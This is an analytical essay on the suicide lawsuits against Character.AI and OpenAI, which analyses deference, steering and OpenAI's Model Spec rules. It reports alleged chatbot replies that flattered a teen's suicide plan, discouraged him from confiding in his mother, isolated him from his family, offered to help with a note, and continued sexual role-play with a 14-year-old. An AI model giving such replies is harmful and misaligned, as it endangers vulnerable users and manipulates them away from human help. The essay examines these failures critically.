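# Chatbot suicide lawsuits and the limits of deference to users

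## The two cases and what deference means in them

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI* are American lawsuits in which parents seek to hold chatbot makers legally responsible for the suicide of a teenage son. Both chatbots run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to produce a plausible reply. The parents argue that the software went along with what a vulnerable teenager felt, believed and planned, when it should have stopped, objected or firmly pointed him to other people. No court has yet decided whether they are right.

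### The parties and their claims

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy from Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on the service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024 in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the service; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The founders had built chatbots at Google before leaving in 2021, and Google rehired them in August 2024 under a deal that also licensed their company's model. In the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), Garcia's lawyers at Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project argued that a court could treat Google as a co-creator of the product because it had allegedly supplied money, staff and technology.

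Garcia's main claim is strict product liability, which requires her to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. She alleges a design defect (a flaw in a product's design that makes it unreasonably dangerous) and a failure to warn children and parents. Her other claims include negligence, wrongful death, breach of Florida's consumer protection law, unjust enrichment from her son's data, and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the whole suit. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that the judge dismissed the emotional distress claim and let most of the rest go forward.

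Adam Raine, a Californian, was 16 when he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, since September 2024. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, filed their *Complaint* (2025) in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025 against three OpenAI companies, chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors they could not yet name. Four of their seven claims concern the product: design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The wrongful death claim covers the family's own loss, and a "survival action" covers what Adam could have sued for had he lived.

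The remaining claim, under California's unfair competition law, bears most directly on how a chatbot should respond to its user. In the *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the Raines in October 2025, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychotherapy, which requires a licence in California. A licensed therapist has duties that apply even when a client wishes otherwise, and the Raines contend that ChatGPT spoke to their son in something like a therapist's manner without taking on those duties.

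OpenAI denies responsibility. It responded in November 2025 that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, that he had broken the terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI has also argued that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from product liability law.

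### What the court papers can establish

A complaint is one side's account, written by lawyers to win the case. The Raines make their allegations about themselves from personal knowledge and all others "upon information and belief," the standard phrase for what a plaintiff has some reason to believe but has not proved. Nearly all their allegations about decisions inside OpenAI are of the second kind. The chat logs are more reliable because they record what the chatbot wrote. But they cannot show why engineers built the system as they did or whether the death would have happened anyway, and the plaintiff's lawyers chose which excerpts to include in the complaint.

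The papers' similar wording suggests a shared legal theory, but it does not independently confirm that the chatbot features they describe had the alleged effect. The Raines' amended complaint lists features that OpenAI allegedly designed to create dependency: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, "heightened sycophancy", encouragement of longer exchanges and round-the-clock availability. (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or of their interests.) Lawyers in seven other suits against OpenAI used almost exactly the same list in November 2025. Garcia (2025) had used several of the same phrases that September, in testimony to the US Senate about companion chatbots, a different kind of product.

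The ruling that let Garcia's suit proceed did not resolve any of this either. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy. Garcia never had to prove those facts, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. A settlement does not establish who was at fault, since a defendant may pay because it expects to lose or because a trial would cost more and bring bad publicity. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that October, and CBS News, in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, quoted its chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The bankruptcy is evidence of how much litigation can cost a company, but it does not show who was right.

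*Raine* is still pending. On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge issued an order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* joining *Raine* with eleven other suits in a single coordinated proceeding, over the Raines' opposition. By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

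### A companion and an assistant

Character.AI is a companion chatbot that plays a character or a friend. Users talk to premade characters or create their own. To create one, a user supplies a name, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, an opening greeting and an optional longer "definition", usually sample dialogue. The company's model writes everything the character says after the greeting. Garcia's lawyers quote the company's advertising, which promised "AIs that feel alive", and allege that some of the most popular characters presented themselves as mental health professionals.

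ChatGPT is a general assistant, a chatbot built for many tasks. Adam Raine used it in ordinary ways for the first months, according to Edelson and colleagues, his parents' lawyers. He asked about geometry, chemical formulas and Spanish verbs, then about university admissions and California's rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he began to write about loneliness and the deaths of his grandmother and his dog. By then, the lawyers allege, ChatGPT had "transitioned into the role of confidant and therapist".

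The difference matters because users ask the two products for different things. Someone who opens a companion app is asking for fiction, and the service is to stay in character. Breaking character to ask whether the user is safe spoils the fiction, so a designer who wants to keep users happy always has a reason to avoid it. The user's messages are also harder to interpret, since a line about dying may be part of the story. A general assistant has no story to maintain. It is built to treat each message as a task, and the typical danger is that it handles an alarming message like any other.

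In practice, assistants and companions are hard to separate. If the Raines' account is accurate, Adam turned an assistant into a companion by talking to it differently, with no change of product, account or settings. A rule limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered his use. Covering it would have required a rule that applied to companionship in any app, and a system that could detect the change as it happened in a history that was mostly homework.

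### What it means for a chatbot to defer

In these cases, deference means letting the user's judgment, wishes or framing determine how the chatbot responds. The term covers several things that are easy to confuse, and they are easier to tell apart in a case where nobody is in danger than in the lawsuits.

Suppose a 34-year-old accountant tells a chatbot that she is going to resign and open a bakery. She says she dreads every Monday, and the chatbot believes her. That is deference to a feeling, and it is almost always right, because nobody is in a better position to know. She adds that her town badly needs a bakery. Accepting that is deference to a belief, and she may be wrong, since three bakeries may have closed there in two years. Then she asks for a resignation letter and no advice. If the chatbot treats the matter as a writing job from then on, it defers to her framing of the task. If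 it goes on to draw up a timetable for giving notice, signing a lease and applying for a loan, it defers to her plan. If she wants to talk about the bakery until two in the morning and the chatbot keeps replying, it defers to her wish to continue, which does not require agreeing with anything she has written.

A chatbot can defer to a user in one of these ways without deferring in the others. It can accept her dread while disputing her view of the market, or call her plan reckless and still draft the letter. The second response is deference without sycophancy, because the chatbot gives its honest opinion and then does what she asks. It would be sycophantic to call the plan brilliant because she seems to want to hear it.

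For the accountant, deference is a sensible default, though a useful adviser would check her factual beliefs. She knows her savings, her family and her tolerance for boredom, while the chatbot has only a few paragraphs from her. She will bear most of the loss if the bakery fails, and she can recover from it, probably with debts but with her qualifications intact. Adults are generally entitled to make their own mistakes, and a chatbot that doesn't allow for this is of little use to them. ChatGPT also had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, by OpenAI's count, so if it obstructed every choice it rated imprudent, it would impose one company's idea of a prudent life on all of them.

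A general accusation of "validation" can cover very different behaviour. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's design led it to "continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". Validating a boy's sadness, his belief that nobody could help him, and a plan to die are three different things, and each would need its own evidence. Any decent listener would do the first. Some of what the parents allege is not deference. The Raines contend that ChatGPT drew their son away from a family he felt close to, which would be steering him. One complaint about Character.AI is that it defers too little. Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project contend that its characters disregard users' instructions and can behave sexually even after a user tells them not to.

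### When the default should give way

What should override the default when the user is young, distressed or dependent on the chatbot? Each condition weakens a different part of the case for the accountant.

Youth weakens the presumption that the user is entitled to decide. The law already treats a child's choices as provisional in many settings, and Garcia's lawyers rely on this when they disaffirm, on her behalf, any user agreement that Sewell may have accepted. A user in distress is also less likely to know what is best for him. A person in acute despair still knows how he feels, but he may be badly wrong to expect that he will always feel this way, and if he acts on that belief he cannot recover as he could from a failed business.

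Dependence is the most awkward of the three for a chatbot maker, because it casts doubt on whether the user's wish is their own. Garcia testified that companies had built chatbots to mirror and validate children's emotions and to encourage long conversations. If that is true, the product is partly responsible for a child's wish to keep talking, and the company cannot use that wish to justify continuing the conversation. Similarly, a chatbot that defers to a plan or belief that formed over weeks of its replies may be deferring indirectly to its own earlier output.

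The cases don't yield a simple rule for when a chatbot should defer to a user. A 16-year-old choosing his school subjects needs no protection from himself, and a grieving widow who wants to talk at night may be doing something sensible. Withdrawing deference can also do harm, because a system that ends the conversation at the first dark remark may cut off a person who has told nobody else how they feel.

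Whom the Raines' proposed injunction would affect depends on what triggers each measure. They want OpenAI to report to parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts, a rule based on age. They also want ChatGPT to end a conversation automatically when suicide methods or self-harm come up. Because that rule is based on subject matter, it would apply to a 50-year-old crime novelist as well as a 16-year-old boy. The warnings they request about psychological dependency are meant to inform users' decisions while leaving those decisions to them.

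OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to outside help more than 100 times. In effect, it is claiming that ChatGPT did set aside its default of deferring to the user. A crisis referral directs the user to a trusted person, an emergency service or a helpline such as 988, the American suicide and crisis line. The Raines do not dispute that ChatGPT gave out hotline information, but they call such replies "surface-level" and allege that the system still went on engaging with suicidal users. On their account, ChatGPT made referrals while continuing to defer, and the value of the referrals depends on what else was in the conversations.

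## What the chatbots are alleged to have gone along with

Outsiders know what else was in those conversations only from excerpts, most of which the families' lawyers chose. The excerpts contain a great deal of deference, but they also contain steering, which the word "validation" tends to hide. A chatbot defers when it follows the user's feeling, belief, framing, plan or wish to continue, and steers when it moves the user towards something he has not chosen or away from something he was about to do. If the accountant mentions that she may ring her sister before resigning, and the chatbot tells her she would be wiser not to, it has overridden her judgment, and a tendency to agree with users cannot explain why.

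Steering is not wrong in itself, since crisis referrals also steer users, who usually have not asked for them. Readers can tell steering from deference only if they know what the user wanted before the chatbot replied, and many excerpts leave that out.

### Setzer on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023. His mother's lawyers, Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project, say most of his conversations were with characters from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, including Daenerys Targaryen, whom he called "Dany". He used invented names such as Daenero. The role-play was romantic and, the lawyers allege, repeatedly sexual, although he had mentioned his age in the chats. These allegations come from the original complaint, which the lawyers later amended. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* on the motions to dismiss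 deals with the amended version.

A chatbot that stays in character as a lover is deferring to the user's framing, because the user wants a story and the model continues it. The lawyers also allege that the product initiated the sexual exchanges, which would be steering the user. This difference matters less than usual when the user is 14, because an adult who merely went along with such a story would also be at fault.

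The character allegedly told Setzer that she loved him and wanted him to be with her no matter what. In an undated journal entry, he wrote that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when apart. Garcia's lawyers argue that he was too young to understand that Daenerys was not real. The entry, which he wrote outside the app, suggests that he thought his absence could hurt her, though it doesn't quite prove the lawyers' claim. A user who believes this has a reason to come back even if they don't enjoy the story.

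At some point Setzer told the character that he was thinking about suicide. The lawyers allege that it then returned to the subject "over and over" and asked whether he had a plan. A crisis counsellor might ask the same question to judge how urgently he needed help, but the character could not act on the answer. When he mentioned a doubt about suicide, it allegedly replied that this was no reason to hold back. Neither the repetition nor that reply was deference, because deferring to Setzer's own judgment at that moment would have meant heeding his doubt.

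The last exchange is harder to classify. On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone after trouble at school. He wrote in his journal that he would do anything to be with Dany again. He found the phone five days later. According to the police report the lawyers cite, he opened Character.AI and told Dany that he was coming home, and the character encouraged him to come. He died by suicide moments later. Central Florida Public Media (2024) and WUSF (2024) began their reports on the lawsuit with this exchange.

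Within the story, a lover who has been away for five days says he is on his way back, and the other is glad. With hindsight, "home" seems to mean death. The message alone supports either reading, and a system that checked only that message would probably have let it through. The case against the character's reply is that Setzer had already talked about suicide, so when he wrote about going home to someone who does not exist, the chatbot should have asked him plainly, outside the fiction, what he meant.

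Two gaps make these chats hard to interpret. Garcia's lawyers believe that users could edit a character's replies and that the app then marked them "edited". Some of Setzer's chats carry that mark, and his mother cannot see the original wording. An edited reply is partly the user's own writing, and it would have influenced what the character wrote next. The second gap is the cause of his mental health problems. A therapist saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, without knowing that he used Character.AI. The lawyers blame the app for both conditions. He had been using it for about seven months, so the dates are consistent with their claim, but also with the possibility that he became distressed for other reasons and turned to the app as a result.

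The settlement spared Character.AI from answering these allegations at trial. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* quotes a joint statement in which the company and Social Media Victims Law Center credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The company had announced the previous autumn that users under 18 could no longer hold back-and-forth conversations with its characters, and it acknowledged "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers should use the technology. As Duffy reports them, these statements are about policy and give no other account of what the characters wrote to Setzer.

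### Raine on ChatGPT

Adam Raine began to confide in ChatGPT in late autumn 2024, when he asked why he felt lonely and anxious but not sad. According to Edelson and colleagues, the chatbot explained emotional numbness and asked whether he wanted to explore his feelings. When he wrote that he felt nothing after the deaths of his dog and grandmother, it replied that numbness can be how the brain protects itself. When he called life meaningless, it named the philosophies that hold this view and asked what still mattered to him, and he answered that he lived for his family.

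The lawyers portray these exchanges as ChatGPT drawing a boy in, and they fault it for not suggesting professional help. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) describes the early replies as "words of empathy, support and hope", which seems a fairer description of most of them. ChatGPT accepted a feeling and asked a question that led to one of the most hopeful answers in the complaint. But at one point it also deferred to a belief, telling him that his mindset "makes sense in its own dark way".

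In December he wrote that he never acted on intrusive thoughts but found it calming to know that suicide was possible. ChatGPT told him that there was no shame in this and that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an escape. That may well be true, and hearing it may make a person feel less alone. But the reply, as the lawyers quote it, does not challenge the belief that suicide is something to take comfort in, or suggest that he talk to anyone.

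Edelson and colleagues allege that from January 2025 ChatGPT answered Adam's questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding crisis resources before it continued. Adam presented some of these requests as fiction, but the lawyers contend that ChatGPT acknowledged in its replies that he might have another reason for asking. They say it deferred to his fictional framing and, as his questions became more specific, went along with his plan.

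Some of the ChatGPT replies that the lawyers quote against OpenAI are better than the lawyers acknowledge. On 10 March Adam asked whether ChatGPT would consider him suicidal. It answered that he was describing suicidal ideation, the clinical term for persistent thoughts of suicide, and told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". A crisis worker could have said much the same, but would then have done more. When he later wrote that he was going to end his life that night, ChatGPT responded to each message with what the lawyers call gentle suggestions to reach out for help, but they object that it then continued the conversation.

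The complaint describes four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, and says Adam told ChatGPT about each one. After the first, he wrote that nobody else knew. ChatGPT thanked him for trusting it and, in the quoted passage, did not urge him to tell anyone. Two days later he sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether people would notice it. ChatGPT said that they might, and suggested how to cover it if he did not want attention. It was deferring to a wish it had guessed at, and the guess seems to have been wrong, because Adam soon reported that he had deliberately tried to let his mother see the mark and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT sympathised, which was reasonable, but then added that it must feel as if he could disappear without anyone reacting, and told him, "You're not invisible to me." Adam had not written that nobody would care; ChatGPT introduced that idea.

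On 27 March, after another attempt, he told ChatGPT that he felt no harm. It contradicted him, warned that his life could still be in danger and suggested medical attention. A few hours later, he described a difficult conversation with his mother about his mental health, and ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about such pain for now. Minutes after that, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his intentions in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it and wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you."

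This is the clearest example of steering in either complaint. Adam wanted someone to stop him, and a chatbot that did what its user wished would have helped someone find him. Another exchange follows the same pattern. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", but that ChatGPT had seen everything. The reply gave him a reason to discount the one living person he had said he felt close to.

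In the April exchanges, as Edelson and colleagues quote them, ChatGPT again deferred to him, this time on beliefs and plans that could kill him. On 4 April he sent photographs of injuries. ChatGPT gave first aid advice, but when he insisted that the injuries were minor, it dropped the subject and talked about his depression. Two days later he described a plan for his death, and ChatGPT praised it as "strangely coherent", which was sycophantic as well as deferential. The next day he said that suicide felt inevitable, but that he wanted to wait for the first day of school to see whether anything changed. His wish to wait was a chance to start a different conversation, but ChatGPT treated it as a symbolic part of the plan and told him that the timing made "complete sense".

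On 10 April he wrote that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT answered that he did not owe it to them to survive and offered to help him write them a letter, which he had not asked for in the quoted exchange. ChatGPT deferred to him by treating his plan as settled, then steered him by proposing a further step in it. The lawyers' two descriptions of this offer are slightly inconsistent. Early in the complaint they say that five days before his death ChatGPT offered to write a first draft, but in the passage they quote, from the day before he died, it offered to help. The New York Times reported that he left no note. The lawyers allege that in his last hours ChatGPT helped him take alcohol from his parents without waking them, answered technical questions about his preparations, and told him that it would not call his wish to die irrational.

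### OpenAI's account of the same chats

OpenAI contends that these excerpts are misleading. In its court filing of 25 November 2025, it argues that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause the death (Insurance Journal, 2025). Besides its count of more than 100 referrals, the company cites Adam's statements to ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for years and that, in his last weeks, he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted, who ignored him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the filing's list of possible causes, which includes "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

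The complaint supports OpenAI's point that Adam was at risk earlier. In the 10 April exchange, he wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. But that history does not show that ChatGPT left his suicidal thoughts no worse, and a history like his makes it dangerous to agree with a user's despair. Whether he broke OpenAI's terms of use is a question for the courts, and the answer would not show how ChatGPT responded when he did what the terms prohibited.

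The claim about ignored cries for help seems to conflict with Adam's statement that only ChatGPT knew of his attempts. Both could be true if he had dropped hints that people missed, as he said his mother had. The chats record his impression of how others reacted, and they may have seen it differently. If he was trying to tell people and they didn't understand, the advice to avoid opening up to his mother looks worse, because he needed help telling them more plainly.

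Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, nevertheless told employees in an internal message quoted by The New York Times that some of the responses in Adam's final days showed "areas where our safeguards did not work as intended". OpenAI can accept this and still deny that the responses caused his death, but it cannot consistently suggest that the trouble lay only in how he used the product.

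### How referrals and harmful replies coexist

A language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, so it can recommend a helpline in one message and give bad advice in the next, or even later in the same message. OpenAI had also decided that the chatbot should share crisis resources and keep talking, which a member of its safety team called a middle ground. The employee told The New York Times that an earlier version offered a crisis hotline and otherwise refused to engage. Experts then advised the company that continued dialogue might support people better, and users said they found the cut-off jarring.

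How well a helpline referral works depends on the conversation that follows it. Adam's father found helpline messages "again and again" in the chats, particularly where his son had asked for specific information about methods. The advice about his mother came when Adam was describing his family and not asking for anything dangerous. If the full record follows the same pattern, ChatGPT's training made it better at catching dangerous requests than dangerous advice in its own replies. Even if ChatGPT did refer him to help a hundred times, it may not have done so in the exchanges where he was deciding whether to tell someone.

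The totals that each side cites cannot settle this. The Washington Post, drawing on an analysis of Adam's account that the family's lawyers supplied, counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI's figure is higher, perhaps because it includes suggestions to talk to a trusted person. Either number is small beside the hundreds of messages a day that the complaint alleges by April. Edelson and colleagues count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT and 213 by Adam, which they present as evidence that ChatGPT kept the subject going. But chatbot replies tend to be much longer than the messages they answer. Every referral to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by its full name also contains the word, so some of the mentions that the lawyers hold against ChatGPT may be referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence.

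Only the full transcripts could show how often ChatGPT encouraged Adam to talk to his parents, or whether the replies of 27 March were typical. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used "selective portions" of the chats, and says it gave the transcripts to the court under seal to limit how much sensitive evidence became public. It added in December that the family wanted only a select portion to stay sealed. The family had earlier declined to give the full transcript to The New York Times. The conversations were still not public at the end of December, according to a Washington Post passage that Currier (2025) reproduces on a blog.

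The lawyers also left words out within a single quotation. In the exchange about leaving a sign in his room, they put an ellipsis between ChatGPT's request that he not leave one and its invitation to be seen "in this space". The missing words might be trivial, or they might include a plea to tell someone directly. OpenAI's count of referrals is selective too, since it leaves out everything ChatGPT wrote around them. Courts may eventually open such records. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that a federal judge rejected the company's attempt to keep chats linked to a school shooting in Canada confidential, and ordered their release with most redactions removed.

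### What "defer less" would have prevented

If the allegations are accurate, a rule requiring chatbots to defer less to users at risk would have prevented many of the worst replies. ChatGPT would not have praised Adam's plan, agreed with its timing or answered questions about his preparations. It would have kept insisting that he get his injuries treated. On Character.AI, the same rule would have ended the sexual role-play with 14-year-old Setzer, and it might have interrupted the last exchange if the system had taken his earlier messages into account.

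A rule that chatbots should give less weight to what users want would not have stopped them from steering the boys. When Adam wanted to be found, and when Setzer hesitated, each boy's own inclination was safer than the reply he received, so a chatbot that gave even less weight to his wishes could have done more damage. Applying the rule to feelings might also have done harm, because a colder answer to Adam's first messages about loneliness could have taught him not to mention it again.

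What a reply steers the user towards matters at least as much as how far it defers to him. A chatbot can follow a suicidal user's wish to talk to someone and refuse to follow his wish to die, and most people would see no inconsistency in that. But to refuse, it has to recognise a suicide plan, which Setzer's last message shows can be hard. A rule against discouraging contact with other people is easier to follow, because the chatbot only has to check its own reply. The rule would need an exception for users with good reason to fear a particular parent, and the chatbot should help them find someone else to tell. ChatGPT came close to this on 27 March, when it offered to help Adam think through who might be safest to talk to, but it then offered the alternative of keeping the matter "just here, just us".

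## What the written rules told the models to do about suicide

ChatGPT offered to keep Adam Raine's secret "just here, just us". In the amended complaint, the Raines' lawyers, Edelson and colleagues, allege that OpenAI had removed a rule that would have protected Adam. They argue that the company "Deliberately Dismantled Core Safety Features" in two steps, in May 2024 and February 2025. There are less serious explanations for the reply. OpenAI may have had no rule against it, conflicting rules, or a sound rule that the model broke. The allegation matters because a written rule shows what OpenAI decided, even if a particular bad reply was an accident. It is also easier to check than most of the lawyers' claims, because OpenAI has published its rules since May 2024.

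### The refusal rule of 2022

The oldest text in the dispute is a set of guidelines from July 2022, which the lawyers quote in part. It lists seven kinds of inappropriate content, including hate, malware and self-harm, and calls for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requests any of them. OpenAI defined the self-harm category as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". The guidelines seem to be meant for the people who wrote sample replies for training, since they tell the reader to "still take on a task".

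The wording that Edelson and colleagues quote is narrower than their reading of it. They read it as banning any discussion of suicide and requiring ChatGPT to refuse when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. But the wording covers requests for content, and a boy who writes that he feels hopeless has not requested any. "Depicts" could cover a short story and perhaps some factual questions, but it is hard to apply to a user's confession of suicidal thoughts.

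ChatGPT may have been stricter in practice than this text required. An OpenAI employee told The New York Times about an early version that responded with a hotline and a refusal, which fits the lawyers' account. But OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day the Raines sued, dates the change to early 2023. Since then, OpenAI says, it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and "shift into supportive, empathic language". If so, flat refusal ended more than a year before the date in the complaint. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that version of events, and only its internal training instructions from those months could confirm it.

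### The Model Spec of May 2024

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (8 May 2024) announced the first draft of the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Five days later, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The draft distinguishes rules, which users and outside developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) contains both of the instructions at issue. One is a rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". The other is a default for conversations about mental health, which says the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation". It should also give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources "when applicable".

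The lawyers call this "an unresolvable contradiction" and say that OpenAI added the ban only after telling ChatGPT to remain in the conversation "no matter what", which is the lawyers' wording. In the draft, the ban outranks the instruction to stay, and the paragraph about staying refers back to the ban. The two are also not hard to combine, since anyone can refuse to help a friend with something dangerous and keep talking to him.

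The lawyers are right that OpenAI had come to oppose cold refusals. The draft includes sample replies to a user who says he might kill himself. OpenAI marks as wrong a reply in which the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject, and another in which it says it is not a therapist and passes on a hotline number.

A more serious tension comes from a default that the complaint does not emphasize. Under the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind", OpenAI told the assistant to inform users without trying to influence them, and to accept that they can believe whatever they want. In the example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the approved reply ends with the assistant saying that it is not there to persuade him. This does little harm when the subject is the shape of the Earth, but the same attitude leaves a user unchallenged when he believes that his family would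 be better off without him. OpenAI surely did not intend this, but both instructions were defaults and it ranked neither above the other.

The timing also complicates the Raines' case. OpenAI stated in the draft that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", so a model launched five days later is very unlikely to have learned from it. But OpenAI added that parts of the draft came from documents it had already used in preference training, which adjusts a model towards replies that people score highly. The instruction to stay in the conversation may therefore be older than the complaint alleges, in which case OpenAI made the change earlier and without telling the public.

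### The version of February 2025

In the revision of 12 February 2025, two months before Adam died, OpenAI (2025) sorted its instructions into levels of authority. It placed the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at the highest level, "platform", which no user or developer can override. It placed the guidance on mental health conversations at the "user" level, so a user can expressly ask for something different.

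Edelson and colleagues allege that this revision removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content and left only advice to "take extra care" and "try" to prevent harm. OpenAI did move the ban, which in 2024 was next to the rule on dangerous information. The 2025 version counts dangerous information as disallowed content and puts the suicide and self-harm ban under a separate heading among "risky situations". But the ban kept its wording and rank, and the sample refusal under it is longer and kinder than before. The passage the lawyers quote about trying to prevent harm is a neighbouring rule, whose examples include a gas leak and a chainsaw.

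The list of disallowed content still included "detailed, actionable steps" for activities that could harm people, with no exception for informational or historical questions. On a natural reading, that covers instructions for suicide. The lawyers also omit the words "To the extent it is safe and feasible" from the start of the sentence they rely on to present user autonomy as the new priority.

The lawyers also argue that ChatGPT had to refuse requests about suicide but had no way to identify them, because it had to "assume best intentions" and could not ask users what they meant. OpenAI did tell its models to assume best intentions, but it applied this to ambiguous requests outside the areas it had restricted, and self-harm was a restricted area. The bar on asking is in a passage about illicit behaviour and rules out only questions meant to decide whether to refuse. The lawyers blame the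 rushed launch of GPT-4o for this bar, yet the May 2024 draft encouraged clarifying questions whenever a request was markedly unclear.

They also allege that ChatGPT's programming made it ignore the accumulated evidence of Adam's intent. If it did, it was not following the written rules, because OpenAI told the model, at the highest level, to interpret instructions in light of context and, where available, the user's history. A model that learned not to ask questions about one subject might still carry that habit over to another, but the habit would come from training, not from a written rule.

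A less conspicuous change helps the Raines more. The 2024 draft told the assistant to encourage users to seek support. The 2025 version told it to "gently encourage users to consider seeking additional support", praise what they were doing well "and/or" provide crisis resources, all "when appropriate". A chatbot that praised a user's courage and mentioned no outside help could arguably have complied. The instruction that the assistant "should not" leave the conversation also became "should never". OpenAI did add a duty, at the highest level, always to advise immediate help for a user in imminent danger. The rules therefore became firmer about plain danger but looser about the period before it, and Adam had been confiding in ChatGPT for months before the first attempt that the complaint describes.

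Other instructions favoured deference. OpenAI compared the assistant to a conscientious employee who may push back but remains "respectful of the user's final decisions". That model suits the accountant with her bakery much better than someone who has decided to die. OpenAI also told the assistant to support users' thinking without trying "to influence or constrain their conclusions". But the same passage prohibited psychological manipulation and selective emphasis, so it did not permit ChatGPT to talk Adam out of confiding in his family.

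In April, ChatGPT told Adam that he did not owe anyone survival. The lawyers say this reply followed the February guidance exactly, because it acknowledged his emotion, reassured him and kept him talking. The reply broadly did those things, but as the complaint quotes it, it also broke OpenAI's instructions not to normalise harmful behaviour, not to pretend to know what a user was going through and, above all, not to encourage self-harm.

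Edelson and colleagues also point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. This increase is consistent with their claim that the revision made ChatGPT more dangerous, but also with Adam's condition getting worse for other reasons. The date of a revision is a poor guide to when ChatGPT changed, since OpenAI warned in this one that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". For the same reason, OpenAI cannot use its firm written ban as evidence of how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI (2025) dated its next revision 11 April, the day Adam died, which was too late to have shaped his conversations.

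### Why a chatbot should not simply hang up

The complaint describes the rule "never change or quit the conversation" as a way to keep people using the product. OpenAI replies that it neither aims to hold people's attention nor measures success by time spent. The wording cannot establish the motive, because a company that wanted long sessions might write the same sentence as one that had listened to crisis workers.

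There are clinical reasons to keep talking with a suicidal user, whatever OpenAI's motives. A person who admits to suicidal thoughts has often told nobody else, and admitting them takes some courage. If the listener ends the conversation, the person may conclude that he is a burden and may be less willing to tell someone else. He is also alone again when he may be in most danger. Crisis counsellors therefore keep a caller talking, and use the time to ask directly about suicide, find out whether there is a plan, help him through the next few hours and bring in someone who can be with him.

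OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes a similar purpose, which is to provide a supportive space that also guides people to friends, family or a professional. But in its mental health guidance of 2024 and 2025, the company asked the model to show a counsellor's patience and left out most of a counsellor's tasks. It did not require the model to ask whether a user was thinking about suicide, though the phrase "explore what they are experiencing" would allow the question. It also did not specify what should change after a user had repeatedly dismissed referrals, or when a human should take over.

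The automatic cut-off in the Raines' proposed injunction would bring back the approach that experts had advised OpenAI against. The Raines would have a better argument if they objected to how little OpenAI asked ChatGPT to do while it stayed in the conversation.

### What OpenAI has added since

In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the highest level of authority "root", and on 27 October it issued a revision with new guidance on users' wellbeing. There OpenAI (2025) still told the assistant never to leave a mental health conversation, but several other passages read like responses to the complaint.

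Under OpenAI's current rules, the assistant should affirm what a user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might cause distress. OpenAI wrote this rule for delusions and mania, and its examples include a man who thinks newsreaders can read his mind. Separating feelings from beliefs would have been just as useful in Adam's case, where ChatGPT often accepted both.

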